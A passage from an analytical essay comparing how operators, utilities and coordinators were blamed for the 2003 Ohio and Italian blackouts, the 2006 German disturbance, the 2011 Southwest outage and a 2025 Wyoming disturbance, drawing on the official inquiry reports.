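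FirstEnergy might not have managed the cut in 14 minutes. The 1,500 megawatts was 22 percent of the 6,715 megawatts that Cleveland and Akron were using that day. In 1977, Con Edison's operator could disconnect about the same share of his company's load by remote control, but FirstEnergy had few remotely controlled switches for this purpose. Its emergency plan was mainly for generation shortages, when staff could go out and disconnect groups of customers in rotation. The company also had no automatic scheme to cut load when voltage fell.

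Working alarms would therefore have given the operators a realistic chance, but no guarantee, of preventing the wider blackout. The operators would have learned that Harding-Chamberlin was out, but they would still have needed a contingency analysis to discover the N-1 breach. FirstEnergy did not run these analyses routinely, and the automatic version had been troublesome since the company installed it in 1995. The operators would also have had to black out part of Cleveland or Akron while every line was still within its limit, or soon after the first one exceeded it.

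AEP's experience is another reason for doubt. Its alarms worked, and at about 15:35 its operators spotted the overload on Star-South Canton. They asked PJM to relieve it by cutting 350 megawatts of scheduled power sales between companies. PJM was still checking this unusually large request when the line failed. The Task Force calculated that the cut would have had little effect, and that only substantial load shedding around Cleveland would have worked. None of the four organisations called for load shedding, whereas in New York the pool dispatcher had repeatedly told the operator to do it.

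### From the control room to the company

The first official account, published by the Task Force in November 2003, already put much of the responsibility on FirstEnergy. It named three groups of causes, and the group concerning the control room mostly listed things the company had not provided. FirstEnergy had no procedure for telling operators whether their tools were working, no proper tests after repairs and no alternative display of the whole grid. Later reports also examined decisions that the company and its regulators had made years earlier.

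| Subject | Interim findings, November 2003 | Final findings, April 2004 | Industry findings, July 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy's understanding of its own grid | Not listed as a cause | Cause | Deficiency, but not a cause |
| Awareness of conditions that afternoon | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Trees under the lines | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Support from reliability coordinators | Cause | Cause | Cause |

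The April report added a group of causes related to planning. FirstEnergy had not done the long-term studies that would have shown how vulnerable Cleveland and Akron were to a voltage collapse, and it ran the grid with unsuitable voltage limits. ECAR, the industry's regional reliability council, had not independently reviewed those limits. Some of NERC's requirements were so vague that FirstEnergy could read them as permitting inadequate practices.

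NERC published its own analysis three months later and disagreed about how much this had mattered. It called a condition a cause only if the blackout might not have happened without it, and the causes together had to be enough to produce the blackout. Low voltages and thin reserves of reactive power were serious problems, it said, but a voltage collapse had not started the sequence. The evidence supports NERC on that narrow point, since the grid met the N-1 rule until Harding-Chamberlin failed at 15:05. But the missing studies help explain why the operators had so little protection. A company that understood the danger would have had a stronger reason to install automatic load shedding, which does not depend on someone noticing the problem in time.

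NERC's more detailed account of the control room began with FirstEnergy's lack of any means of detecting an alarm failure (cause 1a). It then listed the IT staff's failure to tell the operators (1b), inadequate testing after the restart (1c), the lack of another way to see the whole grid (1d) and the lack of effective contingency analysis (1e). NERC insisted that the causes lay in the decisions, actions and omissions of people and organisations, and did not accept "the alarm processor failed" or a tree touching a line as an explanation.

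The order of NERC's list does not necessarily reflect how much each item mattered. NERC supported cause 1a by stressing that the IT staff could not have known about the alarms between 14:14 and 14:54, but no line was lost for good during those 40 minutes. If the IT staff had telephoned the control room at 14:54, the operators would have known about the problem 11 minutes before Harding-Chamberlin failed. A proper test at 15:08 would still have alerted them three minutes after that failure. An automatic check would have been more reliable than either, because it would not have depended on a busy technician remembering to call. Later rules on monitoring alarms addressed this problem.

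The two inquiries also disagreed about how much poor communication among the operators mattered. The Task Force called the operators' failure to share information the most critical factor delaying their understanding of the clues. The operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from the one responsible for lines, and they kept separate handwritten logs. Nobody systematically briefed the next shift. NERC agreed that communication was poor and added to the confusion, but said that better communication in the control room would not have prevented the blackout. NERC's conclusion seems too confident. By 15:19 different people had heard about failed terminals, figures that would not update and a line event missing from their own records. Any one of these might have been a minor glitch, but someone who knew about all three would have had a good reason to check the alarms.

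While the inquiries were still under way, news reports blamed the bug. GE Energy (2004) objected to the suggestion that its software had caused the blackout and said the operators had access to accurate information. In the same statement, FirstEnergy's chief information officer said that events on one company's system could not explain such a widespread outage. Accurate data was still available, as GE said, but without alarms the operators would have had to search many separate screens to find it, and they had no reason to search while they believed the alarms were working.

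In autumn 2003, before this dispute, GE had sent a correction to the more than 100 companies that used the software. According to CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure*, FirstEnergy had not been running the latest version and had already decided to switch suppliers, and it then sped up the move.

### The standards FirstEnergy broke

NERC identified seven violations of its standards, four of them by FirstEnergy. FirstEnergy's operators did not return the grid to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing the Harding-Chamberlin line, and they did not warn neighbouring companies of the emergency. The company also failed to use its state estimator and contingency analysis to assess the grid, and its monitoring equipment was not good enough to alert the operators. MISO did not notify other coordinators of possible trouble and relied on outdated data, and MISO and PJM had no agreed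 procedure for handling problems near their common boundary.

The interim list of violations included inadequate operator training. The final list dropped it and added inadequate monitoring equipment, but the Task Force still counted training among FirstEnergy's other problems. The operators had learned mainly on the job, had never experienced a major disturbance and had no simulator training. They held NERC certificates, but certification barely covered emergencies.

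It would be unfair to blame the operators for missing a 30-minute deadline when they didn't know the period had begun. It started when a line failed without an alarm and ended at about 15:35, a minute before MISO's warning. AEP's call at 15:19 might have led them to the failed line, but they would have had only 16 minutes to find it, work out the danger and correct it. The company is more clearly responsible for this violation than the people on shift, because it had left them without a working alarm, a wall map of the grid or a routine calculation that would have revealed the breach.

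The operators have less excuse for how they handled the calls than for missing the alarm failure. NERC called them "complicit" in that failure because they had not noticed that the alarms had stopped. That is harsh, since people are poor at noticing that something has stopped happening, and the company could have automated the check. But an operator does not need to be vigilant to follow up a neighbour's second call about the same event. At 15:19 FirstEnergy's operator used the absence of alarms to dismiss evidence that the alarms might not be working. He could have asked the IT staff whether the alarms were working, or looked up the main lines on his screen. NERC thought that operators who knew of the failure would have been only "partially handicapped," because the rest of the system still worked.

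The operators also failed to warn others once they knew they were in trouble. By 15:45 the shift supervisor believed they were losing the system, yet FirstEnergy never declared an emergency or clearly alerted MISO and its neighbours. Even if the operators could not have cut 1,500 megawatts of load in the remaining 20 minutes, they could have telephoned a warning. It probably would not have prevented the blackout by then, because nobody else could have disconnected enough customers around Cleveland, but they still had a duty to give it.

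MISO also had a duty to intervene. FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have given MISO full authority, but the Task Force said MISO should still have directed FirstEnergy to restore the grid to a safe state. But MISO's staff did not know that the Harding-Chamberlin line had failed until they reviewed their records that evening. Their system had received the signal that the line's switches had opened, but it displayed this as a change in switch positions and did not identify the lost line.

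## Italy 2003, Germany 2006 and unclear authority across borders

In Ohio, the neighbouring companies that spotted overloaded lines could not disconnect customers around Cleveland. Six weeks later, a similar separation between those who saw the problem and those who could fix it, this time across a national border, contributed to a blackout of almost all of Italy. Early on 28 September 2003, an operator in Switzerland knew that a line through the Alps was carrying too much power. The best remedy was in Italy, where operators could have stopped the pumps at hydroelectric plants without cutting off any customers. The Swiss operator telephoned Rome once and asked for far less than was needed.

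Johnson's *Analysing the Causes of the Italian and Swiss Blackout, 28th September 2003* reports that the blackout affected more than 56 million people and left 30,000 stuck on trains. The main technical account is UCTE's *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004). UCTE was then the association of continental Europe's grid companies, so it was investigating its own members. However, experts from uninvolved countries made the final decision if the full committee could not agree. A disclaimer in the report bars its use in court as evidence of misconduct.

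### The plan for losing a line

Seven Swiss companies owned and operated the country's main lines. A coordinating body, ETRANS, monitored the Swiss grid as a whole and dealt with grid companies abroad. It had one operator on shift that night. Its counterpart GRTN ran the Italian grid from Rome.

At 03:00 Italy was importing about 6,950 megawatts, a quarter of its demand. Demand is usually low at that hour, but the lines through Switzerland were still heavily loaded because traders sent Italy as much cheap foreign power as the grid allowed, day and night. Pumped-storage plants, which pump water uphill at night and later release it through turbines, accounted for about 3,500 megawatts of Italian demand.

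Two of the main Swiss lines carrying this power were the Lukmanier and the San Bernardino. ETRANS had correctly calculated that losing the Lukmanier line would overload the San Bernardino line. It still regarded the grid as meeting the N-1 rule, because that line could tolerate the overload for a short time while operators corrected it. Under ETRANS's checklist for this event, the operator had to call GRTN, report the loss of the line, and ask the Italians to stop their pumps and increase generation.

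### From the first tree to the second

At 03:01:42 the Lukmanier line short-circuited through a tree while carrying 86 percent of its maximum load. The San Bernardino line took over much of the flow, and its load rose to about 110 percent of its capacity.

The ETRANS operator and the grid company Atel first tried to reconnect the failed line. This usually works after contact with a tree, because the branch has burned away. But the alternating voltages at the line's two ends were now 42 degrees out of step (a full cycle is 360 degrees). A safety device blocked reconnection above 30 degrees because the jolt could damage nearby generators. The last attempt failed at 03:08.

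At 03:10:47 ETRANS called GRTN and asked it to reduce imports by 300 megawatts. Italy was importing up to 300 megawatts more than scheduled, so ETRANS was in effect asking GRTN to return to the schedule. GRTN did so by 03:21, mostly by raising generation. But the reduction was spread across all of Italy's borders, and only a small part relieved the San Bernardino line. The Swiss companies also rearranged some of their equipment, to little effect, and ETRANS did not call GRTN again.

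The San Bernardino line short-circuited through another tree at 03:25:21. Its conductors had reached 103°C, above their permitted maximum of 80°C. About 12 seconds later, Italy had lost nearly all its connections to the rest of the European grid.

Italy might still have avoided a blackout after the separation. The Italian government's inquiry, Commissione d'Indagine's *Black-out del sistema elettrico italiano del 28 settembre 2003* (2003), found that automatic devices disconnected about 11,200 megawatts of pumps and customers, far more than the roughly 6,600 megawatts of supply lost in the separation. But large power plants supplying 4,700 megawatts shut down too early, some because their protective relays acted at a higher frequency than the standard. Many smaller plants also disconnected, and the grid collapsed two and a half minutes after the separation. Errors in Switzerland therefore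 explain why Italy lost its imports, but the loss of plants inside Italy turned this into a national blackout.

### One call, two accounts

ETRANS and GRTN agree that the call was about 300 megawatts but agree on little else. ETRANS says its operator reported the loss of the Lukmanier line and the overload on the San Bernardino. GRTN says it heard only the request. ETRANS's log supports its version, but neither side gave investigators a recording. An emergency procedure agreed between the Swiss, Italian and French operators required a fax, which would have settled the dispute. According to ETRANS's records, it sent the first fax to Rome at 04:34, more than an hour after the blackout. GRTN says it received no fax until 09:41.

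The size of the request probably mattered more than the disputed words. According to the Commissione d'Indagine, restoring the grid to a safe state would have taken more than 2,000 megawatts, and GRTN could have supplied over 3,000. Whatever else the ETRANS operator said, asking for only 300 suggested that nothing serious was wrong. The Italian operator treated the request as a routine correction and carried it out by normal procedures.

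It is less clear how much the Italian operator, GRTN, could see without being told. UCTE noted that GRTN received live data on the most important Swiss lines, though less complete than the data on its own grid. The Commissione d'Indagine wrote that GRTN had no live picture of the Swiss grid beyond the border lines, and no alarms for it. Both concluded that GRTN had no duty to act unprompted. The one visible sign was a drop of about 700 megawatts in the flow on a line from Switzerland into Italy when the Lukmanier line failed. The Italian commission thought this could have alerted GRTN, but GRTN regarded such changes as ordinary.

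ETRANS hadn't called the French grid company, RTE, either, but at 03:02 RTE ordered two power plants to raise their output because it had noticed that the changed flows would overload one of its own lines if another failed. So the disturbance was visible from abroad within a minute. That doesn't show that GRTN was negligent, because GRTN reported no such danger on its own grid.

### The argument over blame

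Each side blamed the other almost at once. The Irish Times' *Italian blackout raises questions about EU grids* quoted an Atel spokesman saying that the Italians "did not react properly." When UCTE's interim report criticised the Swiss response in October, ETRANS called the findings "one-sided," according to Swissinfo's *Swiss blamed for Italian blackout*. A month later, the Swiss Federal Office of Energy took ETRANS's side. Its inquiry summary, *SFOE report underscores need for binding electricity trading regulations throughout Europe* (2003), said that GRTN had reacted too slowly and that the underlying cause was a conflict between trading interests and safe operation. After criticism from Italy and France, the office added in *Blackout in Italy* (2003) that it was not trying to blame any particular party.

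The Italian and French energy regulators, AEEG and CRE, investigated together and reached almost the opposite conclusion. Their *Report on the events of September 28th, 2003 culminating in the separation* (2004) called the Swiss operating decisions the direct cause of the second line's failure. The Swiss companies had refused to give the regulators any data, so the regulators relied on what UCTE and the Swiss authorities had published about events in Switzerland. This limits what they could establish about the Swiss companies' options, but their main facts came from sources with no reason to favour Italy.

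The regulators had a good answer to the Swiss complaint about trading. Commercial schedules and physical flows never match exactly on a grid with many connected paths, and operators plan for the physical flows. Seconds before the Lukmanier line failed, 3,651 megawatts were crossing from Switzerland into Italy, slightly less than the 3,686 forecast. ETRANS should therefore have been ready for a flow of that size.

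UCTE found no fault with the call's practical effect, since ETRANS asked for 300 megawatts and got them. But it listed the inadequate request and the lack of urgency together as a decisive cause of the blackout, and gave the origin as "human factor." AEEG and CRE said that, whatever the two operators had told each other, ETRANS had informed its neighbours much too late and in the wrong way.

Several of the problems labelled "human factor" could not have been fixed by the operator during the shift. UCTE itself found that the operators did not know the San Bernardino line could bear its overload for only about 15 minutes. ETRANS's contingency analysis did not calculate the angle between the ends of a failed line, so nothing warned the operator that reconnection would not work. AEEG and CRE argued that simple calculations the day before would have revealed this problem. UCTE's rules required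 operators to restore N-1 security as soon as possible but set no deadline, whereas North American rules allowed 30 minutes and Nordic rules allowed 15.

The trees were not the operator's responsibility either. That summer, inspectors had found that trees near the Lukmanier line needed cutting, including on the stretch where it failed, and had scheduled the work for November onwards. Swiss regulators found that the line owners had followed the rules. But under those rules, sag was calculated for conductors at 40°C, and the companies ran them much hotter.

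The operator was responsible for some failings. The checklist gave the right remedy for this event, and the operator could have followed it without knowing about the 15-minute limit. The operator could also have called Rome while Atel was still trying to reconnect the line, and again when the overload persisted. ETRANS had a precedent from September 2000, when the same two lines failed 25 minutes apart and Italy stayed connected by raising its generation by 1,800 megawatts. That incident led to the fax procedure that nobody followed in 2003.

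AEEG's *Resoconto dell'attività conoscitiva in ordine alla interruzione del servizio elettrico* (2004) repeated the criticism of the Swiss companies, but said the evidence did not yet establish who was liable within AEEG's jurisdiction. It proposed separate proceedings that could lead to sanctions, and gave the example of Italian companies that disagreed about who should have done what while restoring power.

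### Who had the authority to stop the pumps?

UCTE and the regulators disagreed about whether the Swiss grid had been safe before the first failure. UCTE said the grid met the N-1 rule, because operators could remove the resulting overload by stopping pumps in Italy. Operators had helped each other this way before, though without any formal agreement. AEEG and CRE replied that the rules allowed a grid company to count on a neighbour's help only if the neighbour had agreed beforehand. GRTN said it had never promised to have pumps running or to stop them on request.

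The regulators' reading of the rule is more convincing. An informal habit of helping is a weak basis for a safety plan, particularly when there are only about 15 minutes to carry it out. Still, the missing agreement doesn't explain much of the delay that night. GRTN had the authority to stop the pumps, plenty of them were running, and it never refused a request. By the regulators' figures, it delivered 425 megawatts, more than ETRANS had asked for.

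Divided authority hampered the response in less obvious ways. ETRANS could not switch the Swiss lines itself, so its only operator spent the first nine minutes coordinating with the companies that could. UCTE had received formal assurance that ETRANS's operators had the powers they needed, but AEEG and CRE pointed out that ETRANS had no direct control over the grids of Atel and EGL, another Swiss company. This also made it doubtful that ETRANS could have relieved the line quickly by changing generation within Switzerland. The Italian operator controlled the pumps but depended on a short telephone call to learn why they mattered.

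In December 2003 ETRANS and GRTN decided that each would guarantee security with its own countermeasures, and that they would agree in advance on any shared ones. They also installed direct telephone lines and voice recorders.

### How much time the Swiss operator had

The time available depends on which deadline is used. UCTE estimated that the San Bernardino line would become too hot and sag too far after 15 minutes, but the line lasted almost nine minutes longer.

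| Starting point | Minutes until the 15-minute limit (about 03:17) | Minutes until the line failed (03:25) |
|---|---|---|
| The Lukmanier line fails (03:01:42) | 15 | 24 |
| The last attempt to reconnect it fails (03:08) | 9 | 17 |
| ETRANS calls GRTN (03:10:47) | 6 | 15 |
| GRTN completes the reduction (03:21) | None | 4 |

UCTE estimated that GRTN could order the pumps to stop within about five minutes. If the Swiss operator had taken one minute to notice the initial failure, gone straight to the checklist for two minutes and then spent two explaining the request by telephone, the whole response would have taken 10 minutes. That would have left 5 minutes before the limit and nearly 14 before the line failed.

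The attempts at reconnection used up that margin, but there was still time to act before the second line failed. If ETRANS had asked for the pumps to be shut down in the call at 03:10:47, relief would have come shortly before 03:18, after two minutes of conversation and five of switching. That is about a minute past the limit but more than seven minutes before the second line failed. The Commissione d'Indagine concluded that a large enough request would have prevented the blackout. The delay increased the risk, but asking for too little was the more serious mistake.

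The Swiss accused GRTN of being too slow. GRTN took about 10 minutes to make a small change when it could have stopped the pumps in 5. UCTE calculated that even 300 megawatts might have kept the San Bernardino line in a tolerable condition if the overload ended within 15 minutes and the trees were far enough away. Faster action might have helped, though it would not have restored N-1 security. But GRTN would have needed to know that it had only 6 minutes. ETRANS's operators didn't know about the limit, so they can't have passed it on, whichever version of the call is true.

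### Germany 2006 and the calculation nobody ran

The operators look more at fault in the European disturbance of 4 November 2006, because they created the emergency themselves. The disturbance began in northern Germany at about 22:10 and split the continental grid into three parts. Modern Power Systems reported that it cut power to more than 15 million households.

The grid company E.ON Netz had agreed to switch off a high-voltage line over the river Ems so that a new cruise ship could pass underneath. It planned to do this in the early hours of 5 November and told neighbouring grid companies. The shipyard then asked to bring the passage forward by about three hours. E.ON agreed, but it told the other companies only on the evening of the 4th, when it was too late to reduce the cross-border power sales scheduled for the new time.

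Before switching off the Ems line at about 21:38, E.ON's operators checked the flows on their grid and saw nothing over its limit. They relied on their experience instead of running an N-1 calculation for the grid without the line. They could not tell from normal flows alone whether the grid would still meet the N-1 rule.

Much of the power now moved to other lines, including one between the grids of E.ON and its neighbour RWE. Each company set the protection at its own end of this line, and RWE's relay would disconnect the line at a lower current than E.ON's. RWE phoned E.ON a few minutes after the switching about its lower limit. The current stayed below that limit for almost half an hour. Then it rose, and at about 22:08 RWE called again to ask for urgent action.

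E.ON's operators responded about two minutes later by connecting two sections of a substation, which they expected to reduce the flow. They did not simulate the change or agree on it with RWE first. The change apparently increased the flow instead. RWE's relay disconnected the line within seconds, and the cascade began.

E.ON accepted responsibility the next day. Agence Europe's *E.ON seeks to clear itself by attributing blackout on 4 November* (2006) reported that the company's own inquiry blamed "errors of human assessment" and ruled out technical failure. That phrase fits the missing calculation well, but it could also cover decisions made outside the control room, such as accepting a new time at short notice and telling the neighbours late. UCTE's *Final Report* on the disturbance also examined operator training and communication between grid companies.

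RWE's operators were in much the same position as the Swiss in 2003. They could see that the shared line was close to its limit, but E.ON controlled the switching that had overloaded it. E.ON's operators had less of an excuse than GRTN's, because RWE had told them about the lower limit in time for them to act on it. The differing relay settings made the line easier to misjudge and the power sales left fewer options, but neither prevented E.ON from running the calculation.

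Operators in Germany had about 32 minutes between the initial switching and the hurried switching at 22:10. They had 29 minutes left at RWE's first call and only 2 at its last. If an N-1 calculation took 10 minutes, the allowance used for Ohio, and changing the output of power plants took another 15, operators who started at the first call would have finished with about 4 minutes left. By the last call they had no time for a proper check, so it would be harsh to judge them mainly on the switching at 22:10.

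But they were under no such pressure before 21:38. No line had failed, and the only deadline was the ship's. If the calculation had shown a danger, E.ON could have left the line in service and made the ship wait.

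## Arizona and California 2011 and the limits of what operators could see

On 8 September 2011, a technician for the grid company Arizona Public Service missed a step while disconnecting equipment at a substation, and the American Southwest lost a power line. Less than eleven minutes later, all of San Diego lost power. The line was lost by accident, unlike the one E.ON's operators switched off in 2006 without calculating whether the grid could do without it, but none of the affected companies had correctly predicted the result. Staff of the federal regulator and the standards body investigated together and counted about 2.7 million customers without electricity in Arizona, southern California and Baja California in Mexico, some of them for 12 hours (FERC and NERC, 2012). That equates to at least five million people (FERC, 2014).

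### The missed step

Shortly before 14:00 a protective device had bypassed a bank of capacitors on the 500-kilovolt Hassayampa-North Gila line, which carried power from Arizona towards San Diego. The company sent the technician to isolate the bank. He had done this kind of switching about a dozen times. The company's operator read him steps 6 to 16 of a written order, and he repeated each one back and marked it before he began.

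He completed step 6 but wrote the time beside step 8, because he was busy arranging for a crew to help with a later step. After several minutes and several conversations, he looked at the sheet and carried on from step 9. Step 8 would have closed a switch that gave the current a path around the capacitors. Without that path, the switch in step 9 was still carrying current when he opened it, and the current arced across the gap. He could not close the switch again, so he stayed underneath the arc and kept cranking, hoping to break it and limit the damage. At 15:27:39 the arcs on two of the line's three phases met, and relays disconnected the line.

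The technician had the order in his hand, the authority to carry it out and no deadline, so losing the line was his fault. But it was an ordinary slip, and the procedure had few safeguards against it. He and the operator confirmed eleven steps at once, and then he worked alone. If he had reported each step as he finished it, the operator would probably have noticed the jump from step 6 to step 9.

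### Eleven minutes

Power could reach San Diego by three routes. The line that failed was part of the southern route. The northern route had five lines, which ran past the San Onofre nuclear plant. The middle route used the smaller lines of the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), which supplies a desert region of southeastern California, and of the Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency. When the southern route failed, most of its 1,391 megawatts shifted to the northern route, and about 23 percent flowed through the smaller lines in the middle.

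An automatic scheme at San Onofre would cut the northern lines if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amps. The current climbed towards that limit as equipment elsewhere failed:

| Time | Event | Current on the northern lines afterwards (amps) |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | The Hassayampa-North Gila line disconnects | 5,900 |
| 15:28:16 | IID's two Coachella Valley transformers start to disconnect, less than a second apart | 6,600 |
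| 15:32:10 | IID's Ramon transformer disconnects and voltage collapses nearby | 7,200, after a peak of 7,800 |
| 15:35:40 to 15:37:41 | More transformers and a power plant disconnect, mostly around Yuma, Arizona | 7,800 |
| 15:37:55 | An IID line disconnects, leaving southern IID dependent on San Diego | 8,400 |
| 15:37:58 | A second automatic scheme disconnects 432 megawatts of generation in Mexico | 9,500 |
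| 15:38:02 | The same scheme cuts the link between IID and San Diego | 8,700 |
| 15:38:21 | The San Onofre scheme cuts the northern lines | None |

San Diego, Yuma and Baja California were now cut off from the rest of the grid and had far too little generation. Automatic load shedding disconnected up to 75 percent of San Diego's demand within 1.3 seconds, but generators were also shutting down, and by 15:38:38 the power system in all three areas had collapsed.

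Some of the damage came from devices that worked as designed. The scheme that disconnected the Mexican generators was meant to protect a transformer in IID, but it made the shortage around San Diego worse. In the investigators' simulation, cutting only the link and leaving the generators running reduced the current on the northern lines to about 7,730 amps, and San Diego would probably have kept its power. The San Onofre scheme had never operated before, and nobody had studied what it would do to neighbouring grids.

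### Why one lost line should not have mattered

The Hassayampa-North Gila line had failed several times before, most recently on 7 July, without causing a cascade. FERC and NERC concluded that the grid was not meeting the N-1 rule on 8 September, and none of its operators knew this.

Grid companies are supposed to find such problems the day before by running a contingency analysis on a forecast of the next day's grid. Arizona Public Service did no next-day studies and relied on seasonal studies and an annual manual. IID had a policy of doing next-day studies daily but averaged no more than two a week between April and October 2011. For 8 September, it apparently updated the forecasts but reused old results.

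IID's model of its neighbours was also wrong. It assumed a summer peak with nearly every power plant running, but by September plants had begun shutting down for maintenance while the heat continued. The model overstated the generation available in the area by more than 1,000 megawatts. More than 600 of those megawatts were at a plant in Mexico connected to a substation that IID partly owned. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which ran most of California's high-voltage grid, had posted the outage on its public website, but IID did not know about it. The investigators simulated 600 megawatts more generation at that substation and 600 less in Arizona. In that simulation, losing the line loaded the Coachella Valley transformers to 111 percent of their normal rating, well below the 127 percent at which their relays acted.

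Other companies had left those transformers out of their studies. By convention, the industry counted equipment as part of the main grid only if it ran at 100 kilovolts or more, and the low side of the transformers ran at 92. Yet IID's 92-kilovolt network lay parallel to the main grid's lines, so about 12 percent of the lost line's power flowed through it. The reliability coordinator for the western grid, the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), had the transformers in its model but had not set alarms for them.

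Operators had the same blind spots during the cascade. Some companies received live data from only one or two points outside their own territory. IID saw its flows change, but neither it nor the Mexican grid company could see that the Arizona line was out. CAISO could not see that IID had lost its transformers.

IID's contingency analysis did produce one warning. At about 14:44, 44 minutes before the line failed, it calculated that losing one Coachella Valley transformer would overload the other enough to disconnect it. The operator was not watching the results, which IID did not keep on display, and the program's alarms made no sound. Unlike the alarm software in Ohio in 2003, which had stopped, IID's software was working, but the company had not made sure operators would notice the serious weakness it found.

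### What the operators could have done

After the line was lost, IID's operators had 37 seconds before the first transformer disconnected. IID had set the relays only slightly above the transformers' emergency rating, which left operators no time to act. Its written plan for losing both transformers was to start gas turbines afterwards. No operator could have made that plan work, because even the fastest turbines needed about 10 minutes and the Ramon transformer stayed connected for less than four. It stayed connected that long only because its relay was set to 207 percent of the normal rating instead of the intended 120.

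IID had a better opportunity to act in the 44 minutes before the failure. If its operators had taken two minutes to notice the contingency result, ten to work out a remedy and ten to start turbines, they would have finished with 22 minutes to spare. The warning was about losing a transformer, not a line in Arizona, but reducing the load on the transformers would have helped in both cases. FERC and NERC thought it could have reduced the effects of losing the line, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented the blackout.

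How much blame the IID operator deserves depends on what the company expected of him. The temperature in IID's territory reached 115°F (46°C) that day and demand was near its peak, so a careful operator had reason to look at the contingency results. But IID had given him an alarm that made no sound, and it introduced the instruction to keep the display open only after the blackout, so the company deserves more of the blame than he does.

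WECC's operator had the widest view of the grid and the authority to order load shedding. He promptly called Arizona Public Service, which told him the line would be back within minutes. That estimate was wrong because the voltages at the two ends of the line were too far out of step to reconnect it. The same problem had kept Swiss operators from reconnecting a line in 2003. Arizona Public Service's operators could not see the difference in phase angle on their displays at the time. The line returned to service at 16:51.

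Relying on that estimate was reasonable at first, but became less so when the operator noticed that IID's transformers had disconnected but kept concentrating on the Arizona line. WECC issued no orders during the disturbance.

CAISO's operators saw that the northern lines were over their ordinary limit of 2,500 megawatts and believed they had 30 minutes to correct it. From 15:35 they called on small power plants that needed 10 to 20 minutes to start. But they had no alarm for the San Onofre scheme, which would act at about 3,100 megawatts and leave them far less than 30 minutes.

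Load shedding was the only remedy fast enough. San Diego's grid company estimated that it could have disconnected about 240 megawatts in two to two and a half minutes, but nobody asked it to, and it did not know there was a need. That amount probably would not have been enough. By the investigators' figures, it would have reduced the current on the northern lines by roughly 620 amps, from the 8,700 flowing just before the separation to about 8,080, still slightly over the 8,000-amp limit. A somewhat larger cut might have worked, and there was time for one if operators had started within the first few minutes. FERC and NERC said earlier action might have prevented the separation if operators had had a procedure for shedding load near that limit and training on it. Since they had neither, the operators can hardly be blamed for not acting sooner.

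### How the inquiry ranked the slip

FERC and NERC wrote that the loss of the line "initiated the event, but was not the sole cause." They attributed the grid's failure to withstand it primarily to weak planning and poor awareness of live conditions, which they noted had also contributed to the 2003 blackout. They listed as lesser causes the neglect of lower-voltage equipment, the failure to recognise certain critical limits, unstudied protection schemes and the lack of tools for reconnecting lines. Their summary of causes omits the technician's mistake, which they described in detail and classified in a footnote as a "place keeping" error. WECC's *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response* records that the inquiry made 27 recommendations and that NERC's president raised eight broader concerns in a July 2012 letter.

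San Diego would have kept its power that afternoon if the technician had performed step 8. Better planning would also have prevented the blackout, so asking what would have prevented it does not settle which failure was worse. The N-1 rule helps because it makes grid companies responsible for being ready when a line fails, whether through lightning, worn equipment or human error. If lightning had knocked out the same line at 15:27, the grid would have had the same overloaded transformers and the same unstudied schemes. The technician was therefore at fault for the loss of one line, while the companies and their coordinator were at fault for the grid's inability to withstand that loss.

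This reasoning does not excuse everyone. Con Edison's operator in 1977 also faced a grid that others had left vulnerable, but it was his job to contain the damage by shedding load. The technician did not have that job and could not have known how weak the grid was.

### Who paid

NERC's standards had become mandatory after 2003, so violators could now be fined. FERC settled with the organisations separately. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2014) dealt with Arizona Public Service, and FERC approved IID's settlement a month later. The WECC settlement, which FERC (2015) announced the following May, was larger than the other two combined.

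| Organisation | Date | Civil penalty | Share for the US Treasury and NERC | Share for reliability improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona Public Service | July 2014 | $3.25 million | $2 million | $1.25 million |
| IID | August 2014 | $12 million | $3 million | $9 million |
| WECC | May 2015 | $16 million | $3 million | $13 million |

CAISO and Southern California Edison, which owned the San Onofre scheme, also agreed to pay civil penalties. FERC lists a further settlement with the Western Area Power Administration in November 2014. According to FindKnowDo's *FERC Approves Settlement in 2011 Southwest Blackout Case*, IID's agreement covered violations of ten requirements in four operations and planning standards. National Law Review's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) Approves $3.25 Million Civil Penalty* reports that Arizona Public Service neither admitted nor denied its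 violations. WECC took the same position.

Every party to these settlements was an organisation, so no penalty fell on the technician or an operator, though their employers may have disciplined them. The technician's company paid about a fifth as much as the coordinator. That fits the inquiry's ranking of causes, but it is only rough evidence of blame because the parties negotiated the amounts. About three-quarters of the money in the table went into improving the grid.

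### Wyoming 2025

On 13 November 2025 the grid company PacifiCorp opened a 500-kilovolt line in Wyoming for planned maintenance. The surrounding grid broke apart in less than a second, and about 250,000 customers lost power, some for 9.5 hours. WECC and NERC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026) traced the outage to poor communication, weak procedures and faulty tools. Before the switching, PacifiCorp had raised the threshold of a scheme that would otherwise have cut wind generation automatically, as it usually did. This effectively disarmed the scheme, and PacifiCorp did not tell its reliability coordinator, RC West. PacifiCorp's contingency analysis then wrongly showed no problem. The company had never enabled the relevant voltage alarms, which dated from 2020, and its model let many generators supply more reactive power than they physically could. RC West's software showed dangerously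 low voltages, but it had failed to solve contingencies in this area about 64 times in two months, and staff no longer trusted it. RC West expected PacifiCorp to reduce wind generation first, while PacifiCorp believed that a change in another company's maintenance had made this unnecessary. Bleizeffer (2026) observed in *Wyoming authorities call on Rocky Mountain Power to explain role* that the investigators did not expressly assign blame. The state's utility commission summoned PacifiCorp's local subsidiary to a hearing in July 2026.

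The lesson of 2011 had been only partly learned. PacifiCorp and both of the region's coordinators had done next-day studies, and they spoke repeatedly that morning. But the studies missed the danger because the work was delayed from 08:00 to midday, when forecast wind output was more than 1,000 megawatts higher. Models of neighbouring grids were still incomplete, and a company had again left its operators without an alarm for a result that its software had calculated. This time the switching went as planned, with no mistake at a substation. Operators had no chance to intervene after the line opened, but they had time before it did. RC West phoned PacifiCorp at 12:20, 23 minutes before the opening, and asked about a telecommunications fault in Utah. It had doubts about the low voltages, which an engineer was still looking into, and could easily have asked PacifiCorp to wait.

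## Spain, Portugal and Curaçao 2025 and manual control of fast failures

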